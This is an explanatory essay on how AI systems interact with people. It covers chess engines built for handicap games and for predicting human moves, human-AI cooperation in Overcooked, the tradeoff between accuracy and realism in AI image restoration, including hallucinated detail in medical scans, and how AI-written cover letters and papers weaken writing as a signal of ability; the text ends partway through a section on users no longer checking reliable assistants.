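| Its queen, against an opponent without a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 14–20 |

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports the Lenderman match, which was unofficial. The previous best result against grandmasters at this handicap and speed was 7–14, scored by another engine over three matches. Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, also drew a match against Leela at about a minute a game, with Leela playing without a queen (Kaufman (2025), *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

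The long games without a rook come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Players could win prize money, and the organisers took precautions against cheating. Leela moved at blitz speed, as if it had a few minutes for the whole game, and played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card. Its results corresponded to a rating of about 2,321. Everyone who beat it had an accuracy score of at least 97% on the chess site Lichess, while some players lost with 90% to 92%. The winners mostly simplified the position until the extra material decided the game.

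Xiong was the only player to win a $300 prize for beating Leela over a series of games in March 2026, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Several other grandmasters tried and failed. The engine had no network trained for that handicap, so it used one meant for games without a rook.

Part of the method would work against any opponent. A player who is behind should avoid trading pieces, because being outnumbered nine to eight is better than being outnumbered five to four. Kaufman says these engines do far better than normal engines from the same handicaps when playing against programs that imitate people. He expects a smaller but still clear advantage against traditional engines. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler adds that the side giving the handicap often has to accept an even worse position to create winning chances, for example by sacrificing more pawns.

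A ceiling on perfect play doesn't limit how large an advantage an engine can have over people. Leading engines already draw almost every slow game against each other from the normal starting position, but a single change to how Leela's search treats its opponent added 150 Elo points against people, about three times the gain from a typical Stockfish release.

The advantage is limited by how often people make mistakes under the best possible pressure, and more thinking time lowers that limit. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of about 2,909 in fast games and 2,321 in long ones. The opponents were different, but the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that people normally gain about 500 points from this much extra time, so most of the difference probably comes from people making fewer mistakes.

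People can also exploit the engine's habits. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur rated about 2,080 on Lichess, played 14 fast games against Leela, which started each game without a rook. He lost nine and drew five. In two of the draws he blocked the position with pawns and moved his king back and forth, once until move 125. An engine that makes risky moves can lose to someone who knows how to answer them. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this risk to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who stops choosing at random can be exploited.

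### Maia and the prediction of human moves

People who practise against engines may also want an opponent that plays like a person. The usual way to make an easy opponent is to limit how far ahead an engine searches. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson tested whether this limit makes the engine's moves more human.

Researchers divided Lichess players into nine groups by rating, from 1,100 to just under 2,000, and collected about 500,000 positions from each group's games. Stockfish chose the same move as the person at most 41.1% of the time. A version that searched only five moves ahead, counting each player's move separately, matched at most 35.4% of the time. The strongest versions were usually the best predictors, even for fairly weak players. Leela, another chess engine, matched the person's move up to 46.0% of the time.

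The researchers then trained nine networks called Maia, each on 12 million games between players in one rating group. Maia predicts the next human move without searching ahead, because even a little searching made its predictions worse by 5 to 10 percentage points. Each network matched 50.8% to 52.9% of moves in the group it predicted best, which was usually close to the group it had trained on. Maia predicts people's moves better than far stronger engines do, including when people make serious mistakes.

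Some of the remaining error is irreducible, because people make different moves in the same position. Nobody knows how much of it is, but later programs have predicted more of the moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares several programs on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games.

| Program | Moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie | 55.9% |
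| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

In November 2026, *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* used clock information to beat Maia-3 by a further 1.3 points at predicting human moves on a newer set of positions. Its lead was 4.9 points when players were nearly out of time. Some of that gap may exist because Maia-3 had not trained on such hurried moves. But 4.3 of the 4.9 points disappeared when the researchers scrambled the clock data, so new information had raised the limit on prediction, as it has for weather forecasts.

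A model can also imitate one particular person. According to *Matilda* (2026), extra training on a single player's games improved an earlier Maia's predictions by 4 to 5 points, but only with at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000, the version without the extra training was often better.

### Cooking with a partner

When a program works with a person instead of against one, the person's mistakes hurt both of them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the program chooses an option that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the program aims for a team score of 8, but a mistake by its partner leaves them with 1, the lowest score available.

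They tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve as many bowls as they can. Some agents had trained with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. Others had trained with a simple model that imitated recordings of people playing together, about 16 games in each of five kitchens.

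The agents trained with other agents did very well when paired with agents of the same type but much worse with a simulated person. Then 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The teams whose agent had trained with the human model scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Over all five, they scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other types of agent, and in some cases higher than pairs of people.

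In one kitchen, an agent trained with copies of itself used only the top pot. It waited for the person to serve soup from that pot while the person filled the bottom one. In another kitchen, agents trained this way kept walking into people until the people moved aside. Real people learned to work around some of these habits, which probably explains why the gap was smaller than in the simulations.

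Carroll and colleagues consider another explanation, that the human model helped only because it exposed the agent to more varied situations. They think this is unlikely, because the agents trained with a population of partners had the same problem. But those partners may have been too similar to each other. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in one of the kitchens with four agents. Only the agent trained with deliberately varied ways of working together beat the average score of people who had an expert human partner (p = 0.045). Good training partners may therefore not need to imitate people closely, as long as they differ enough from each other.

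An agent trained with partners who use varied methods can still fail to account for differences in what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who prefers to cook tomato soup. An agent trained this way ignored that preference and added onions, which made the soup worthless. All its training partners had aimed for the highest score, so it had never met one with another preference. More recent work, such as *CooT* (2025), trains agents to adapt to a new partner during play.

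### Weaker chess engines that are better partners

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested chess teams that each paired a strong engine with a weak one, a version of Maia that imitates players rated about 1,100. In the tag-team game, a coin toss before every move decides which teammate chooses it, and the two can't consult each other. In "hand and brain", the strong engine names a type of piece and the weak one chooses a move for a piece of that type.

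The opposing team's strong engine was always Leela, with a playing strength of about 3,050. The researchers built three engines to replace Leela on the other team. Tree adds a search to Maia's own predictions. Expector uses Leela to judge positions but chooses moves by simulating what its partner and opponents are likely to do next. Attuned is a copy of Leela trained further on 10,000 games between mixed teams. The table shows each engine's share of the points.

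| Strong engine | In a tag team | As the "brain" | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia (for comparison) | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

(The last column gives the tag-team versions. The version of Attuned built for hand and brain scored 4.5%.)

By the Elo formula, Expector was about 315 points weaker than Leela in ordinary chess, yet its team won the tag-team match by a wide margin. Weakness alone doesn't explain the win, because Maia is also weaker than Leela and did badly in the same role.

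Expector's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, reducing its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points each, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But Expector's partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21. Some of that difference came from Expector setting traps for Leela's weak partner rather than helping its own. A version of Expector that only set traps scored 62.5%, and a version that only helped its partner scored 57.0%.

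All the partners in this study were programs. When the researchers replaced Maia with a weakened Stockfish of similar strength, Expector and Attuned scored only 44%, worse than Leela. Expector did better with 23 models of individual Lichess players, but its median score was only 53.3%. Its advantage therefore depends heavily on how well it can predict its partner. Human experts seem to make similar adjustments. Nakamura has said that when he plays as the brain with a weaker partner, he often chooses worse moves that suit the partner better.

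### Too capable, or missing a skill?

One could object that Leela falls short as a partner because it lacks skill at predicting people, not because it is too capable, and that adding this skill would make it a better partner.

Much of the evidence supports this. In Joshi's experiment, more search made Leela worse only when the search was based on wrong predictions of the opponent's replies. With a better model of the opponent, the same extra search helped a great deal. Expector relies on Leela's evaluations of positions and adds predictions about the other players. It is weak at ordinary chess partly because it uses a much smaller search for each evaluation, and a program could still use Leela's full strength when it plays alone. The same technical advances can also improve both human-like play and strength. The network design behind Maia-3 added more than 100 Elo points to Leela when Monroe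 and colleagues trained it to win rather than to play like a human.

The problem remains despite this objection, because developers may improve the skill they measure and neglect the one they need. Hamade and colleagues also tried training Attuned only on Leela's moves, leaving out Maia's. This raised its score alone against Leela to 36.5% but lowered its tag-team score to 52%, so someone who tested it only in ordinary chess would have chosen the worse partner.

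A program with both skills would still have to decide which to use. No single move is best against every opponent, as the trap in the first example shows, and misjudging a person's strength can badly hurt results. Tree scored only 41.5% when it was designed for a partner rated 1,100 but played with one rated 1,900. Engines designed for the stronger partner still beat Leela when they played with the weaker one, so it may be safer to overestimate people slightly than to expect too many mistakes.

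## Image restoration: why more realistic pictures can be less accurate

Image restoration means recovering a clean picture from one that is blurred, noisy or too small, and the best way to do it can depend on how someone will use the result. Some of the original detail is usually gone, so several different clean pictures could have produced the same damaged one.

Suppose a smudged letter on a scanned page is equally likely to be a c or an e. The two differ only in the crossbar, so a restoration program has to set the darkness of those pixels, from 0 for white to 1 for black. Mid-grey has a squared error of 0.25 whichever letter was there. A sharp letter has an error of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, and it is wrong half the time, so its average error is 0.5. Grey is more accurate by this measure, but it looks less realistic because printed letters don't have grey crossbars.

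### Accuracy and realism

Researchers call the average distance between restored pictures and the true ones distortion. A common measure is the mean squared error, as in the example. Perceptual quality, or realism, is how hard it is to tell restored pictures, as a group, from real ones. Imagine an observer who sees either a real picture or a restored one, with equal probability, and has to say which it is. For the best possible observer,

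success rate = 1/2 + d/2

where d is 0 if the restored pictures have exactly the same statistics as real ones and 1 if the two groups never overlap.

A picture can be realistic without being accurate at all. In a test reported in RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of which were AI-generated and showed no real patient. Only seven noticed the fakes unprompted. Once the radiologists knew some X-rays were fake, they told real from fake 75% of the time on one set of images and 70% on the other, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026).

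### Why no method can have both

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that accuracy and realism conflict once a method is good enough. For each level of distortion D, they define the best realism that any method could achieve:

P(D) = the smallest possible d among methods with average distortion of at most D

The definition of P(D) covers every rule for turning a damaged picture into a restored one, including rules that use random numbers, so a better network can't get below the curve. Allowing more distortion never makes P(D) worse, because every method that met the stricter limit is still allowed. The curve is also convex, because one can mix two methods by choosing between them at random for each picture. It is therefore steepest at the accurate end, where a small gain in accuracy reduces realism the most.

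The most accurate method can also be perfectly realistic in a particular case, but Blau and Michaeli show that no measure of distortion guarantees this when the damage destroys information. Suppose we count wrong letters instead of squared error, and 60% of the smudged letters are e's and the rest are c's. Always printing an e makes the fewest mistakes, 40%, but never produces a c. Printing an e at random 60% of the time and a c otherwise gives the right mix of letters but raises the mistakes to 48%.

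Reducing distortion conflicts with improving realism only near the curve, and a program far from that limit can still improve on both. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold, and none had both the lowest distortion and the best realism.

They also proved that perfect realism is possible with at most twice the lowest achievable mean squared error. One way to achieve it is to pick at random from all the clean pictures that could have produced the damaged one, weighting each by how likely it is. These picks have the same statistics as real pictures, so they are perfectly realistic. The true picture and the random pick are like two independent draws from the same set. The mean squared difference between each draw and the set's weighted average is the lowest achievable error, so the mean squared difference between the two draws is twice that.

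### An example with one number

The cost can be much lower than a doubling. Suppose the "picture" is a single number X, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The observation Y is X plus independent noise, also with variance 1. If a method multiplies Y by a, then

mean squared error = (1 − a)² + a²

The first term comes from shrinking the signal and the second from the noise that remains. The error is lowest when a is 1/2. But Y has a variance of 2, so half of Y has a variance of 0.5, and the restored numbers cluster more closely around 0 than the original ones. The best observer could correctly judge whether a single number was restored or original about 58% of the time, and would rarely be wrong after seeing a hundred numbers from the same source.

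| Method | Mean squared error | Variance of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the observation | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Divide the observation by √2 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Pick a random plausible answer | 1.00 | 1 |
| Pick a random number and ignore the observation | 2.00 | 1 |

The last three methods are all perfectly realistic. Picking a plausible answer means halving the observation and adding fresh noise with a variance of 0.5, which doubles the error. Dividing the observation by √2 gives the right variance without adding noise and raises the error by only 17%.

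Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the exact curve for squared error and one common measure of realism:

lowest error = D* + (P* − P)²

Here D* is the error of the most accurate method, P* is how far its results are from realistic, and P is how far from realistic the user allows them to be. In the example, P* is about 0.29, so perfect realism adds 0.29², or about 0.09, to the error. Going halfway to perfect realism adds a quarter as much.

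Rescaling works here because the observation contains some information about the number. If the damage has destroyed a detail completely, as with the crossbar, there is nothing to rescale, so a realistic method has to invent the detail, and the error doubles. Freirich and colleagues think most real restoration problems fall between these extremes, so picking a random plausible picture is often not the best way to achieve realism.

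### Invented detail in medical images

A doubled error is an average over the whole picture, so a small tumour hardly affects it. In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) added an artificial lesion to a brain scan and then reconstructed the scan from less and less data. With an eighth of the data, the lesion disappeared from both the conventional image and the AI one. The conventional image was obviously too poor to use, but the AI image looked good enough for a diagnosis. The AI image also had a lower average error than a conventional image made from twice as much data, in which the lesion was still visible.

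Delfino and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration also describe a study by Jensen and colleagues that measured the effect on diagnosis. Three readers looked for liver tumours in ordinary CT scans and in scans that used less radiation and an AI reconstruction. They rated the AI images slightly higher for quality, at 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.4, but found only 136 of the 161 tumours in them, compared with 159 in the ordinary scans. The lower dose may explain some or all of the 23 extra misses, because the study changed both the dose and the reconstruction method.

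AI can also add things that were never there. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) shrank 188 CT images of one patient fourfold and had two neural networks enlarge them again. Both had been trained partly for realism, by trying to fool another network that looked for fakes. One enlarged image showed two loops of bowel where the patient had one, and a plaque-like spot that didn't exist. These errors became clear only after a careful comparison with the original. In another image, some fat looked like air, which radiologists are trained to look for because it can be a sign of trouble.

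The researchers divided each image into 64 patches and used an automatic test to flag those that differed too much from the original in medium-sized detail. The test flagged 3.7% to 7.5% of patches, or between two and five per image on average. The more advanced network scored better on average accuracy but had slightly more patches flagged, although some flags may be false alarms.

Ordinary enlargement without AI did far worse, with 37% to 39% of patches flagged, because the test also counts lost detail. So the networks did recover a lot of real information. But their remaining errors are dangerous because they look like anatomy instead of the blur that ordinary enlargement produces.

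*A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* (2025) tested whether experts notice such errors. Pathologists normally dye tissue before examining it under a microscope, but a neural network can instead predict what the dyed tissue would look like from a picture of the undyed tissue. Huang, Li and colleagues made such images with well-trained networks and with networks whose training they had deliberately stopped early. Three pathologists scored the quality of the staining without knowing which kind of network had made each image or seeing the real dyed tissue.

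The comparison covered 127 kidney images, 61 from the poor networks, and 99 lung images, 40 from the poor networks. The pathologists accepted about 98% of the good images, but also some of the poor ones, including kidney images missing several cell nuclei. In a separate case, a poor network left out many of the immune cells in a lung transplant. The image looked well stained, but it could have led a pathologist to conclude wrongly that the patient's body was not rejecting the lung.

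The study shows that experts can't rely on an image's appearance to judge its accuracy. It doesn't show how often such errors would occur in a hospital, because these networks were bad on purpose. The pathologists were also judging the staining, not making a diagnosis.

Better-looking scans can also be more useful. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* reports that sharper AI images helped readers find tumours that had spread to the brain. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026), a review, describes a study that compared two-minute brain scans made using AI with ordinary ten-minute scans. Two specialists agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 of 66 cases. They saw more noise in the fast scans but less blur from patient movement.

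The amount of missing data probably explains much of the difference between these results. According to *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, invented detail becomes more likely as scanners take fewer measurements, because more pictures then fit the data. AI can fill the gaps with patterns it has learned about bodies in general, but it can't supply facts about the patient that the scanner didn't record.

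### Pictures for looking at

Many pictures aren't used for diagnosis. Someone restoring a holiday photo wants grass that looks like grass, and doesn't care whether each blade is in its original place. Delfino and colleagues show a photo that a network enlarged fourfold. The network changed the texture of the grass and distorted some stripes, but the result looks much sharper than ordinary enlargement, and most people would probably prefer it. Video compression is similar. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) points out that engineers have long known that measures of distortion don't match what viewers see. For these uses, realism is the right aim, and minimising squared error would make pictures blurrier for no benefit.

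A picture restored for one purpose may later be used for another. A sharpened frame from a security camera may be fine on the evening news but dangerous if the police use it to read a number plate. In *Deeper, Sharper, Faster* (2024), some restored galaxy images contained point-like sources that were missing from much longer exposures of the same sky. An astronomer counting stars could not ignore these sources, though they would be harmless on a poster.

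### Letting the user choose

Users can choose their own balance between accuracy and realism. Freirich and colleagues proved that, for their measures, the best possible compromise comes from averaging, pixel by pixel, the most accurate restoration of a picture with the most accurate of the perfectly realistic ones. A slider could set the weights, with no need to train a new network for each setting. Real programs only approximate these two restorations, but in a test on photographs, blends of two existing programs still came closer to the theoretical limit than the 12 programs in the comparison. One blend looked more realistic than the output of a well-known program that had almost the same error.

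A blend doesn't show which details are guesses, but a program can show this by producing several plausible restorations of the same scan. If half contain a spot on the liver and half don't, the scan isn't enough to tell whether the spot is real, and the doctor can order another scan. However, the restorations may all match and still be wrong. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) notes that even a large set of training images may lack rare abnormalities, and a network trained without examples of one might leave it out every time.

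The same paper mentions the simpler safeguard of letting radiologists switch off the enhancement if they think it has smoothed over a lesion. This helps only if they suspect a problem, and they have little reason to when the image is convincing. Automatic checks could help. Huang and colleagues built a program that repeatedly converts a stained image back to an undyed one and stains it again, so that errors build up and become easier to detect. It rejected all 101 images from the poor networks in the comparison with pathologists. But recognising images from poor networks is easier than finding a single invented cell in an otherwise good image.

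Restoration has made an image too realistic when the added realism leaves it too inaccurate for its purpose. This may never happen with a holiday photo, but it can happen with a medical scan that still looks slightly blurred.

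## Job applications and research papers: when polished writing stops carrying information

A job application, like a restored medical scan, can look better while giving its reader less information. Employers read cover letters mainly to learn about who wrote them, and a careful letter is useful evidence only if some applicants would not have written one.

Economists call this kind of evidence a signal, something a reader can observe and use to infer a quality they can't see directly. Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, using education as his example. A signal works when it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality. A programmer who understands a job can explain in two minutes how to do it. One who doesn't would have to work it out first, and won't bother if they are applying for fifty jobs without much interest in any of them.

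Suppose 20 people, ten strong and ten weak, apply for a job that is worth $100 to each of them. The employer picks at random from those who send a careful letter, which takes a strong applicant $2 worth of effort and a weak one $15 worth. If only the strong applicants write one, each has a 10% chance of getting the job. That chance is worth $10, which is more than the $2 of effort. A weak applicant who also wrote one would have a one-in-eleven chance, worth about $9, which is less than the $15 of effort. The weak applicants therefore don't write letters, and the employer always hires someone strong.

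Now a language model writes the letter for free, and all 20 applicants use it. Every letter is at least as good as before, but the employer hires a strong applicant only half the time. No applicant gains by giving up the model, because the employer would pass over the only careless letter.

### Tailored letters on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short letter. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that writes the letter.

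Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how well each letter fitted its job, with 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine questions. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered qualities that a reusable letter can have, such as clear English and relevant experience. Tailoring counted double, but a letter almost identical to another by the same person got no points for tailoring. The total ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

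Before ChatGPT, the average letter scored 5.2, and freelancers spent about a minute and a half reading the job post and replying. Employers valued better letters enough that an improvement of one standard deviation raised an applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, when the average bid was about $150. This preference made sense because the same freelancer wrote better-tailored letters when they took longer, and those who took longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

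By the spring of 2024, the average score had risen to 7.5, and to 11.9 for letters from the site's AI tool. The equivalent price cut had fallen to $14.85. Employers therefore still gave letters some weight, although the paper's abstract could give the impression that they didn't. Scores varied more than before, but the differences now carried little information. Among letters from the AI tool, those that took longer scored lower on average. Freelancers who spent more time on an application were still more likely to earn five stars, but employers could no longer see that effort in the letter.

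To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and then removed the letters from it. Employers in the simulation see only prices and a few facts such as reputation and country. Able freelancers tend to have slightly higher costs, so they lose work to cheaper competitors. The most able fifth get hired 19% less often, the least able fifth get hired 14% more often, and average pay falls by 5%. Employers are about as well off as before because lower prices make up for worse hires. The market as a whole loses only about 1% of its value.

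The simulation is an extreme case, because real employers in 2024 still gave letters more than half their earlier weight. Nobody tested the freelancers' ability either, so the model estimates it indirectly from their prices and the effort they put into applying. This estimate assumes that able people find it easier to write a good letter.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the AI tool's arrival on the same site, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and marketing jobs. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The drop came within a month and affected even letters that freelancers had written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which were which. Employers who had hired recently reacted most strongly.

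Employers relied more on freelancers' records instead. The correlation between replies and reputation scores, which summarise past work on the site, rose by 22%. This may make it harder for newcomers to get started. However, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, pay or the share of jobs completed. That fits a simulation in which the totals change little and the main effect is on who gets the work. But if employers had started hiring much worse people, more jobs would probably have gone unfinished, although the data cover only the first five months after the tool's launch.

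### Clearer writing without disappointed employers

An earlier experiment found that help with writing did no visible harm. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) studied 480,948 people who joined an online labour market in June and July 2021. A random half got software that suggested corrections to the spelling, grammar and style of their profiles, which serve as CVs. They were 8% more likely than the other half to find work in their first month or so (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). Employers gave them an average rating of 8.84 out of 10, compared with 8.835 for the others.

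There are two possible explanations for why good writing helps job applicants. In the clarity view, mistakes obscure the facts in a CV, and correcting them helps employers see who is suitable. In the signalling view, the writing itself is evidence of ability, so employers should end up disappointed when they can no longer rely on it, but the ratings support the clarity view.

They may be a blunt test, though. An 8% increase means that about one in fourteen of the hires in the group with the software was extra. Even if employers had rated those extra hires a full point lower, the group's average would have fallen by only about 0.07, which is within its margin of error of 0.10. (The paper estimates that its test was more sensitive than this.)

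The results from the two labour markets can both be right, partly because the help was different. A grammar checker tidies a profile that someone writes once, and that person still has to supply the facts. A language model can write a new letter for every job and make it look as if the applicant has thought about the task. In Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT, employers paid for tailoring but not measurably for the four general qualities, including clear English. Correcting people's grammar would therefore have removed little of the evidence those employers relied on.

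The effect of help also depends on how many applicants have it. If only one of the ten weak applicants in the earlier example gets a free letter, their chance of getting the job rises from zero to 9%, and the employer still hires someone strong ten times out of eleven. If all ten get one, the employer hires someone weak half the time. The 2021 experiment was closer to the first case, because it helped only half the newcomers from one five-week period, and they were competing with established freelancers. It also didn't measure whether the people with help took jobs from others. An 8% gain for some applicants therefore doesn't imply an 8% gain if everyone has the software.

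### When AI makes writing more informative

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, worked out when AI help destroys information and when it adds some. In their model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, expertise, boost from AI and random noise. Everyone ends up making the same effort, so what a reader can learn depends on who gets the largest boost. The share of the variation in expertise that a reader can recover from the pitch is

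(V + C)² / (V × (V + 2C + B + N))

where V, B and N are the variances of expertise, boost and noise, and C is the covariance between expertise and boost. C is positive if experts gain more than novices. As an illustration, let V and N be 1, and let B be 0.25 when AI is available.

| Who gains most from AI | C | Share of variation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0 | 50% |
| Novices | −0.25 | 32% |
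| No pattern | 0 | 44% |
| Experts | 0.25 | 57% |

Even with no pattern, AI makes pitches less informative, because a reader can't tell how much it helped each writer.

The researchers then had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, and asked employers and investors to judge the writers' expertise. Access to ChatGPT increased the judges' errors by 4% to 9%. ChatGPT seemed to help novices slightly more than experts, though this could be chance (p = 0.072). Judges also became more interested in costlier evidence, such as background checks.

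Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, ChatGPT helped experts much more than novices, and the judges became more accurate. A likely reason is that poor English can make experts look like novices, and correcting it helps actual novices less because they have less to say.

### Complex prose in scientific papers

Academic writing used to provide a similar signal. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. They identified probable AI use by comparing the words in each abstract with those GPT-3.5 used when rewriting older abstracts. They measured how complex the prose was by the length of its sentences and words. As a rough sign of quality, they checked whether papers posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a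 peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

Papers with no sign of AI use were more likely to be published if their prose was more complex. AI-assisted papers, whose prose was more complex on average, were less likely to be published the more complex it was. The same reversal appeared with promotional language, and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

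In the model by Cowgill and colleagues, a reversal like this can occur when AI helps weak authors far more than strong ones. Complex prose then becomes a sign of a weak paper, which is still informative if the reader knows which papers used AI. Editors usually don't know, and when papers written with and without AI are mixed together, the opposite relationships between complex prose and quality partly cancel out.

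The cause of the reversal is less certain. The method misses authors who heavily edit what the AI writes, so the AI-assisted group probably contains too many who edited very little and may have been just as careless in their research. Reviewers may also have marked down some papers because the prose sounded machine-written, in which case the reversal would partly reflect style rather than quality.

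The study also found that after authors started using AI, they posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar authors who didn't, depending on the repository. The increase was 43% to 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This is what one would expect if writing in English had been holding many scientists back, though names are a crude guide to someone's first language, and people may start using AI when they already have more to publish. Polished English was always partly a sign of where an author grew up, so losing it as a signal is not entirely bad. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that busy editors will rely on authors' reputations and institutions instead, which would undo some of the benefit.

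### Reactions to the text and to the label

Readers often don't notice that AI has polished a text. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two models rewrite each of six posts from before 2020 with four different prompts. They then showed 214 LinkedIn users a mix of originals and rewrites, without mentioning AI. On average, the rewriting had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found the posts. When asked which posts AI had altered, people were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

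The choice of prompt did make a difference. Readers trusted the posts from the most detailed prompt more, even though it told the model to add an idea that wasn't in the author's original.

A label can change people's reactions even when the content stays the same. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when the paintings were labeled AI-generated. In 13 other experiments with more than 3,000 participants, people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether or not they had already suspected it. Labels don't always have this effect. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers gave short stories an average rating of 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

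Signalling may explain part of the penalty. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study by Rae in which an AI label didn't change readers' trust in the quality of a text but made its author seem less qualified and less hard-working. That reaction is reasonable for an employer, who is judging the author and has lost some evidence of effort. Such evidence matters less to someone who only wants a good story. Signalling doesn't explain as easily why the paintings seemed less beautiful.

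Suspicion can also hurt people who did all the writing themselves. Joos and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which people had written all the Airbnb profiles, but readers trusted hosts less if their profiles were labeled as written with an AI assistant. This penalty tends to appear when readers believe they are seeing a mix of AI and human writing. Freelancer.com had the same mix without labels, and freelancers who tailored their own letters got less credit for it once the AI tool arrived.

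### A video from every author

Evaluators can also ask for something that is still hard to produce without understanding the work. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this for its 2027 meeting. The programme committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The committee expects more mediocre submissions, and talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own papers.

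Every submission therefore needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work and what is new about it. The video doesn't have to be polished, and only the committee and reviewers will see it. Someone who understands the paper can record one fairly easily, but someone who doesn't would have to learn the material first or read out an AI-written script, which a reviewer might or might not notice.

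The conference has also limited each person to five papers, ended anonymous submission and made all submissions public. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. The STOC call for papers exempts minor corrections to the grammar or clarity of the author's own text. This exemption fits the distinction between clarity and signalling, because the ideas are still the author's.

Despite the limits, the public list contains 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years and the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had expected. Watching every video once would take between 555 and 830 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members. The committee plans to use the videos mainly as a check when reviewers suspect that the authors don't understand an AI-generated paper. It still mainly evaluates the written paper and gives substantial weight to clear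 exposition.

Rules like these can favour people who are already established. For its 2027 conference, ICLR lets authors submit up to 20 papers, but only one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. STOC treats newcomers the same as everyone else, but its reviewers can now see who wrote each paper and might start to rely on names, much as employers on Freelancer.com turned to reputation scores. STOC's committee calls its rules experiments, and authors won't learn its decisions until February 2027.

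## Assistants good enough that people stop checking

Users gain less from checking an assistant's work as its mistakes become rarer. If they then check less, more mistakes can go unnoticed even though the assistant makes fewer.

### When checking stops being worthwhile

Suppose someone uses an assistant to answer questions at work, and each wrong answer costs them $10. Checking an answer takes $1 worth of time and catches three quarters of the mistakes. On average, a check saves $7.50 times the assistant's error rate, which is more than the $1 it costs only if the assistant is wrong more than 13.3% of the time. A sensible user checks every answer until the assistant's accuracy reaches 86.7%, then stops checking.

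| Assistant's accuracy | Does the user check? | Final accuracy | User's cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | 95% | $1.50 |
| 86% | Yes | 96.5% | $1.35 |
| 90% | No | 90% | $1.00 |
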